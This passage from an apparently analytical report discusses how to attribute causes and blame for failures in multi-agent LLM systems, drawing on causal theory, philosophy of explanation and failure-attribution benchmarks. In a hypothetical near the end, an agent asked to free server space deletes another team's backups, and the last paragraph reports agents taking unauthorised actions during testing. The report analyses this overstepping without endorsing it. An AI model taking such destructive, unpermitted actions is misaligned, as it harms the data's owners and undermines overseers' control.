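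Another objection is that models with similar training data and fine-tuning all converge on the same behaviour, so the situation would explain little. Ferrarotti and colleagues think this is plausible for isolated models but less so for interacting ones, because identical models can reach different collective outcomes when the starting conditions or the network differ. They add that researchers wouldn't have found such a variety of conventions if uniformity were unavoidable. This variety shows that uniformity is avoidable, but it could still be common. If all models did behave alike, that would show only that the choice of model explained little of the variation, but their shared training could still be an important cause.

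The remaining objection is that LLM agents still fail at simple tasks, and that a single agent often does better than a group. Ferrarotti and colleagues answer that researchers need causal methods to explain these failures too. The studies they cite are from 2024 and 2025, so some of the failures may no longer occur, but their answer doesn't depend on whether they do.

### Following one action through a run

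A more detailed method takes one action in one run and examines how a different action would have changed the outcome. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Agent-Specific Effects* for cases where several agents act in turn. In their example, an AI system recommends treatment C for a patient with sepsis, a clinician accepts it, and the treatment fails. Recommending treatment E might have saved the patient because E is a better treatment, or only because the clinician would have overridden it with something else. Someone assessing the AI system would want to distinguish between these two explanations.

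The method compares three versions of the run. In the first, the AI system recommends E and everyone responds as they would have to that recommendation. In the second, it recommends C, as it actually did. In the third, it still recommends C, but the clinician takes the actions they would have taken if it had recommended E, while the AI system's later actions stay as they were in the actual run. The difference in outcome between the third version and the actual run is the clinician-specific effect of recommending E.

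The 2024 paper uses this idea to split the whole effect between the agents and the environment. For example, suppose two agents share a pond with ten fish. Agent 1 takes six, and agent 2 then takes half of the remaining four, leaving two. If agent 1 had taken two, agent 2 would have taken a quarter of the remaining eight, leaving six.

| Fish left at the end | Agent 2 takes half, as it did | Agent 2 takes a quarter, as it would have |
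|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes six | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 1 takes two | 4 | 6 |

The definitions can be read off this table.

- The total counterfactual effect of taking two fish instead of six is 6 − 2 = 4.
- The total agent-specific effect passes only through later actions. Agent 1 still takes six, but agent 2 takes a quarter, which gives 3 − 2 = 1.
- The state-specific effect passes only through the environment. Agent 1 takes two, but agent 2 still takes half, which gives 4 − 2 = 2.
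- The reverse state-specific effect starts from the imagined run and undoes only the change in the environment, which gives 3 − 6 = −3.

The agent-specific and state-specific effects add up to 3, not 4, because they leave out the interaction. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead prove that

total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect,

which here is 1 − (−3) = 4. The general proof is short. Let Y be the actual outcome, Y_a the expected outcome after the alternative action, and Y_I the expected outcome if the original action stays but all later actions change as they would have done. The agent-specific effect is Y_I − Y and the reverse state-specific effect is Y_I − Y_a. Subtracting one from the other leaves Y_a − Y, which is the total effect.

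This is the same as changing the agents first in the table of cooperation rates. The environment comes last, so its share includes the whole interaction. An equally valid formula could put the environment first, and each share in the pond example would then be 2. The theorem guarantees that the parts add up, but not that this is the only correct way to divide the outcome.

The division also depends on how we describe an action. Half of four fish and a quarter of eight fish are both two fish. If we describe agent 2's action as taking two fish, the agent does the same thing in both runs, so the agent-specific effect is zero and the whole effect of 4 passes through the environment.

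"Environment" here means the changing state of the pond or the patient. The rules by which that state changes stay fixed throughout, so the environment's part does not measure the effect of choosing one rule over another. To find the effect of a visibility rule, we would still have to change the rule.

### Assumptions and results

When chance plays a part, the method has to work out which random influences are compatible with the actual run and keep them the same in the imagined one. Ordinary data can't fully determine this. Suppose an agent says A half the time and B otherwise under either of two rules. The random draws that produce A under one rule might also produce A under the other, or they might produce B. The observed frequencies would be the same in both cases, but what the agent would have said under the other rule would differ.

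Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume that the random influences on different variables are independent, and that each variable's values can be ordered so that a larger random draw never produces a lower value. They call the second assumption noise monotonicity. It implies that the agent in the last example would have said the same word under both rules. It is compatible with any pattern of observed probabilities, so data can't refute it. They acknowledge that causal assumptions of this kind often fail in practice.

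They tested the method on a simulated sepsis ward. In one failed treatment, the clinician had followed the AI system's advice to use mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead chosen drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. About 37 of these 82 percentage points passed through the later actions of the clinician and the AI system, and about 45 through the patient's condition.

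The method then divides each part further. It uses the Shapley value to divide the agents' part among individual agents, whose separate effects need not add up to their joint effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions taken from 600 failed treatments, the discrepancy was as large as 95%. The method divides the environment's part among moments in the run by measuring how much of the uncertainty about that part would disappear if one knew the random influences at each step. In the example, nearly all of the uncertainty came from step 13.

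When the clinician trusted the AI system more and accepted its recommendations more often, the clinician's share of the agents' part fell, as expected. It reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. Because the right direction is easy to predict in this simulator, the result is a check on the method, but it isn't evidence about real wards.

Such a share can leave out an agent's influence on other agents. In another simulation, an LLM planner told two trained agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. When the experimenters made one of these agents pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the planner sent it to a different destination. The method assigned the whole of the agents' part to that agent and none to the planner, because the planner couldn't act on the environment directly. But the agent went to the new destination because the planner told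 it to. The planner gets no credit because the agent's imagined actions already include its response to that instruction, much as a full record of the choices in the word game already reflects the visibility rule.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the shares to assign blame. In the sepsis example, a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI system's responses would receive 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10 instead of all of it. Reducing the blame may well be fair, but the exact figure also depends on the decision to change the agents first and the environment last, which is unrelated to what the clinician could have known.

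## Which cause should the explanation put first?

An explanation can stress one cause without giving it a numerical share. Engineers and courts do this whenever they name "the cause" of a failure they know had many causes. If both the agents and the setting were causes, a real difference between them may justify stressing one. But the emphasis may also come from the question somebody chose to ask.

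### Three questions about one run

In a well-known joke, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. Garfinkel used the joke to show that explanations answer questions of the form "why this rather than that?" The priest wanted to know why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robs banks rather than flower shops.

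The word game allows the same kind of misunderstanding. Suppose T is 0.6 and everybody sees everything. Seven agents open with A and three with B, and from the second round on all ten say A.

| Question | A change that would alter the answer | Cause to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Why do all ten agree rather than split? | Hide the choices, and all ten agree in only about 0.6% of rounds | S |
| Why did they agree on A rather than B? | Make three of the seven open with B instead, and B wins | The first-round choices |
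| Why does A win 79% of such games rather than half? | Lower T to 0.5 | T |

S does not help answer the second question, because visibility would have spread B just as well. T is somewhat relevant, but even neutral agents would have settled on A half the time.

Each answer is correct, so a person can mislead others by choosing a convenient contrast. If a company only asks why one agent made a mistake while its neighbour didn't, it will keep finding faulty agents, because the rules both agents worked under can't explain the difference between them.

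### Actual differences

The philosopher of biology C. Kenneth Waters proposed a test in 2007 that depends less on the speaker's interests. A cause is an actual difference-maker in a population if it varied there and its variation accounts for differences in the outcome. For example, many genes contribute to a fruit fly's eye colour. If the flies in one laboratory differ in only one of those genes, that gene is the actual difference-maker, and the others are only potential ones.

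Suppose a laboratory runs a hundred word games with full visibility, half with agents at T = 0.9 and half at T = 0.1. The first half will almost always end on A and the second half on B. T is the actual difference-maker for the winning word, while S is only a potential one because it never varied. If the laboratory instead used one model and varied the visibility, S would be the actual difference-maker for whether the agents agreed.

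This gives a factual answer once somebody has picked the population, but it doesn't determine which population to pick. It also favours the agents whenever all of a developer's records come from one system with fixed rules.

### Stable causes and specific causes

In 2010 Woodward described two more ways in which causes differ. A causal relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. A cause is specific if its many possible values lead to many different values of the effect, as when turning a radio's dial selects among stations. The radio's power switch is much less specific because it only determines whether there is any sound.

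In the word game, S has the more stable effect. Full visibility leads to agreement whatever the value of T and whichever agents open with A. Agent 3's opening word can affect the winner only if the other nine agents split five to four, which happens in about 49% of games at T = 0.5. But the opening choices are the more specific cause. If the agents could choose from 26 letters, full visibility would still only produce agreement, and the opening choices would determine which letter they agreed on.

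So stability favours S and specificity favours the choices, but constraining variables aren't always the stable ones. In the feed experiment by Pierucci and colleagues, the order of the 48 items was the specific cause, because each new order moved the endorsements to different items. The stable factor was the agents' habit of choosing from the top.

### One way or another

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave a different reason for citing structure in their account of program explanation. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, a particular group of molecules breaks the first bond in the glass. One can explain the crack by describing those molecules, or by citing the water's temperature, which made it nearly certain that some group of molecules would break a bond. In their terms, the temperature "programs for" the crack. They explained social facts the same way. A rise in unemployment may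 program for a rise in crime, although particular people commit the crimes for their own reasons.

Full visibility programs for agreement in the same way, because some first majority or other will form and spread.

Jackson and Pettit thought that the temperature doesn't itself crack the flask and only ensures that something else will. An interventionist needn't accept this, because changing the temperature changes whether the flask cracks. Jackson and Pettit's point about explanation doesn't depend on this claim about causation.

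If a multi-agent system's structure programs for a certain kind of failure, a developer should be able to predict that kind without knowing what the agents will say. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that this "appears feasible" from a system's specification alone. In one of its forecasting cases, agents that criticised one another's answers gave up a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. Both failures fit their systems' designs, but it is easy to match a failure to a design afterwards, so a stricter test would record the prediction before the run.

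### When structure leaves no choice

Ross argues that social structure can be the main part of the explanation because it determines which outcomes are possible. If lenders refuse home loans to Black applicants, an applicant's wish to build wealth by owning a home makes no difference. A structure that leaves a single option also explains why that option occurred, and one that makes an option much easier helps explain why it occurs more often. Ross therefore rejects the view that structure explains only which outcomes were available, while individual choice explains which of them occurred.

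But she argues that when people have real options and no strong pressure towards one of them, their choice explains more than the structure does.

A tight constraint deserves priority only on the further condition that the person would have done something else without it. In the original story, Jason wants to go to work, so restoring the bus would save his job. But suppose he had already decided to stay in bed on the day the city cut the route. The missing bus would limit him just as tightly, yet restoring it wouldn't save his job. Ross includes this condition when she says that the missing bus causes the job loss "given that Jason is willing to attend work", and her argument depends on it as much as on the tightness of the constraint.

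### An agent that could have declined

Suppose an agent is asked to free space on a shared server, and the harness lets it delete any file. It could delete its own temporary files or ask for help, but it deletes another team's backups. A developer repeats the task 100 times with each of two models. Model A deletes the backups twice, and model B deletes them 60 times. Neither model can delete them without permission to delete other teams' files.

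By Ross's standard, the agent's choice explains more than the permission, because the setting left harmless options open and didn't push the agent away from them. This ranking is right if the question is why the agent deleted the backups rather than the temporary files. The setting would have explained more if deleting the backups had been the only way to finish before a deadline, though the agent could still have chosen to miss the deadline.

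Saying that a program "could have declined" means here only that a harmless alternative was available in its setting. If model b had deleted the backups in all 100 trials, that alternative would still have been available, and the reason the model never took it would lie in its weights, so the explanation would still put an agent-level feature first.

The answer changes when there are many agents. If 100 copies of model a work independently, each with a 2% chance of deleting the backups, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 1,000 copies it is practically certain. The permission and the 2% tendency then together program for a deletion by some agent, although every agent could have declined. The culprit's choice explains why that agent deleted files and the others didn't, but not why the company lost backups that week, since another agent would probably have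 deleted some anyway.

### Finding the step at fault

Developers face a practical version of this problem after a failed run, when they have to decide what to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked whether an LLM could find the agent and the step at fault. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts divided the labelling between them, discussed the uncertain cases together and checked one another's labels. The definition behind the labels is counterfactual. For agent i acting at step t,

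Δ(i, t) = 1 if the run failed but would have succeeded with that step corrected, and 0 otherwise.

If several steps have Δ = 1, the earliest is the "decisive error".

They tested three methods with GPT-4o, now an old model. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Showing it one step at a time worked best for naming the step, but with only 14.2% accuracy. Their figures for random guessing average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the best method for finding steps barely beat chance.

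Later studies report higher accuracy. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports 52% to 69% for identifying the responsible agent and 23% to 38% for identifying the step in one setting. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) supplied what each agent had received as well as what it wrote. On 220 new failures, a judging agent that could search these records averaged 65.9% for the agent and 30.3% for the step. Letting it rerun parts of the system raised the figures to 66.7% and 33.3%. Accuracy fell to 54% and 17% when the inputs and the description of the system were removed, so knowing the conditions in which an agent acted helps even when the aim is to decide which agent to blame.

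These scores measure agreement with expert labels, and the labels depend on the rule for choosing among causes. Suppose one agent invents a fact, a verifier fails to notice, and correcting either step would have saved the run. Zhang and colleagues would pick the invention because it came first. From the same facts, Chen and colleagues would pick the verifier's step, because the system could still have recovered until then and catching such errors was the verifier's job.

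The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets the run continue from the corrected step. A run might have separate mistakes at steps 2 and 6, either of which is enough to ruin the answer. If correcting step 2 also makes everything after it correct, step 2 is the decisive error. If the run continues and the second mistake still happens, there is no decisive error, because correcting either step alone leaves the answer wrong.

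*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects the search for a single culprit. In 289 logs, three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to failure. Of the steps that anybody marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts sometimes disagreed because they had different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

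According to In and colleagues, many failures have several valid attributions. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement among experts could also come from oversights, or from one expert being stricter than the others. They also argue that LLMs seemed bad at this task largely because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. In their tests, models ranked the suspect steps much better than chance. But their score measures how closely a ranking resembles the experts' combined one, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy at naming one step.

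### Correcting a step or changing the workflow

In a hypothetical run, a research agent reports the wrong date, a writing agent copies it, and a harness submits the answer without checking it. The run would have succeeded if the research agent had given the right date, or if the workflow had included a competent checker, so both changes pass the same counterfactual test.

Only the first cause can be an answer in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, because Δ applies only to agents' steps. Even a perfectly accurate judge would never name a missing check. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents, each with its own steps and kinds of failure, but it still attributes failures only to agents. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes attribution as a function that takes the system's configuration as an input and returns an agent and a time. It adds that the format could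 extend to failures with several interacting causes. To cover the missing check, the possible answers would have to include changes to the configuration.

A developer can't correct a step in a run that hasn't happened yet, so any lasting repair has to change something that persists between runs, such as the weights, an agent's instructions or the workflow. The faulty step is a clue to which of these needs changing. An agent that often appears at fault may be badly designed, but it may also have the hardest job. In the one hand-built system that Zhang and colleagues studied, the web-browsing agent made more of the decisive errors than any other agent.

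Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, look for causes that persist across runs. They sort the failures in 1,642 recorded runs into 14 kinds. Their figures add up to about 44% of failures for system design, 32% for misalignment between agents, and 24% for checking the result. But 44% isn't the share of failures that a redesign would fix, because the system design category includes agents repeating steps they have already completed, which is agent behaviour that a better model might avoid.

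The paper's direct evidence comes from redesigning a system while keeping the same model. Adding a step that checked the result against the task's overall goal raised the success rate by 15.6%. Another change, which the paper describes as a new workflow in one place and as better role specifications in another, raised it by 9.4%. This report treats a workflow as part of the setting and an agent's instructions as part of the agent, so the second result doesn't clearly favour either. Both results show that some of the original failures could be avoided without changing the model's weights.

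*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to look beyond the first mistake. In 3,211 failed runs, the main problems were in correcting errors and reaching decisions, and many appeared after the agents first saw one another's answers. Hiding those answers for longer might prevent some of these problems, but it might also keep agents from correcting one another. Only an experiment could show whether it would help.

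Ross (2023), in *What are social structural explanations?*, concludes that when social structures cause inequities, we need to change the structures rather than individuals' choices. This conclusion doesn't automatically apply to software, because a developer can replace the agents as well as the rules. The choice between these repairs depends on their costs, their side effects and how many future failures each would prevent.

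### Agents that limit one another

So far the setting has done most of the constraining, but agents can also narrow one another's options. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, measure this for robots and pedestrians on a grid. In each period an agent can stay put or move up to four squares in any of four directions, which makes 17 possible moves. Other agents may block some of them. The feasible action-space reduction that a group G imposes on agent j is

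(n′ − n) / n′,

where n is the number of moves actually open to j, and n′ is the number that would have been open if the members of G had done what people expected of them. (The full formula adds a tiny number to the bottom so that it is never zero.)

Suppose agent j would have ten moves open if everybody else stood still, but two pedestrians step forward and block the same two moves, leaving eight. If either had stood still, the other would still have blocked both moves, so each pedestrian alone scores (8 − 8)/8 = 0, while the pair scores (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2. If we looked only at individuals, we would conclude that nobody restricted agent j. George and colleagues call this a responsibility gap. In their example of a robot crossing the path of seven pedestrians, the robot restricts three of them by itself and the other four only in combination with another pedestrian.

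The opening majority in the word game has the same structure. When seven agents open with A, any three of them together make the difference, but no single one does, because the other six would still be a majority.

The measure treats an agent's move as a constraint on the others for that period. It does not measure the effect of walls, which stay in place in both counts, though one could remove a wall and count again. It would be harder to apply to language-model agents, which can write almost anything, but it would suit cases where their options are easy to list, such as which files an agent can still edit after others have locked some.

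The result also depends on what counts as expected behaviour. George and colleagues assume that everyone should stand still. If we instead expected the robot to keep crossing, its score would be zero because its actual move would match the expected one, even though the pedestrians would have the same moves available. So even this measure of causal responsibility includes a judgement about how agents ought to behave.

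### Causes, blame and liability

Causal responsibility is still much weaker than moral responsibility. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may cause a crash but deserve no blame. People usually blame someone only if that person could have known what they were doing and had enough control to act differently. The law has its own rules, and may hold an employer liable for an employee's mistake or a manufacturer liable for a defect it took reasonable care to avoid.

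In the failure benchmarks, the word "responsible" has a different meaning from all of these. When Chen and colleagues hold a verifier responsible for missing an error, they mean that its task was to catch the error. This may help a developer decide where to look, but it doesn't show that the verifier can deserve blame.

The cause that an explanation puts first may also not lead to the person at fault. In the server example, the agent's choice explains why the backups were deleted rather than the temporary files. The engineer who gave it permission to delete anything may still be negligent, especially if earlier trials had shown what model b tends to do. Blame also does not have to add up to a fixed total, so the engineer and a manager who ignored a warning could each be fully to blame.

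In 2026 some developers said that misconfigured test environments had caused unauthorised actions by the agents they were testing. A misconfiguration can explain why such an action was possible, or why it had effects outside the test. It doesn't explain why the agents went ahead if they could have stopped, or why nobody noticed the mistake in time. It also doesn't show whether other models would have done the same. A developer could find out by running them in a sealed copy of the faulty environment.
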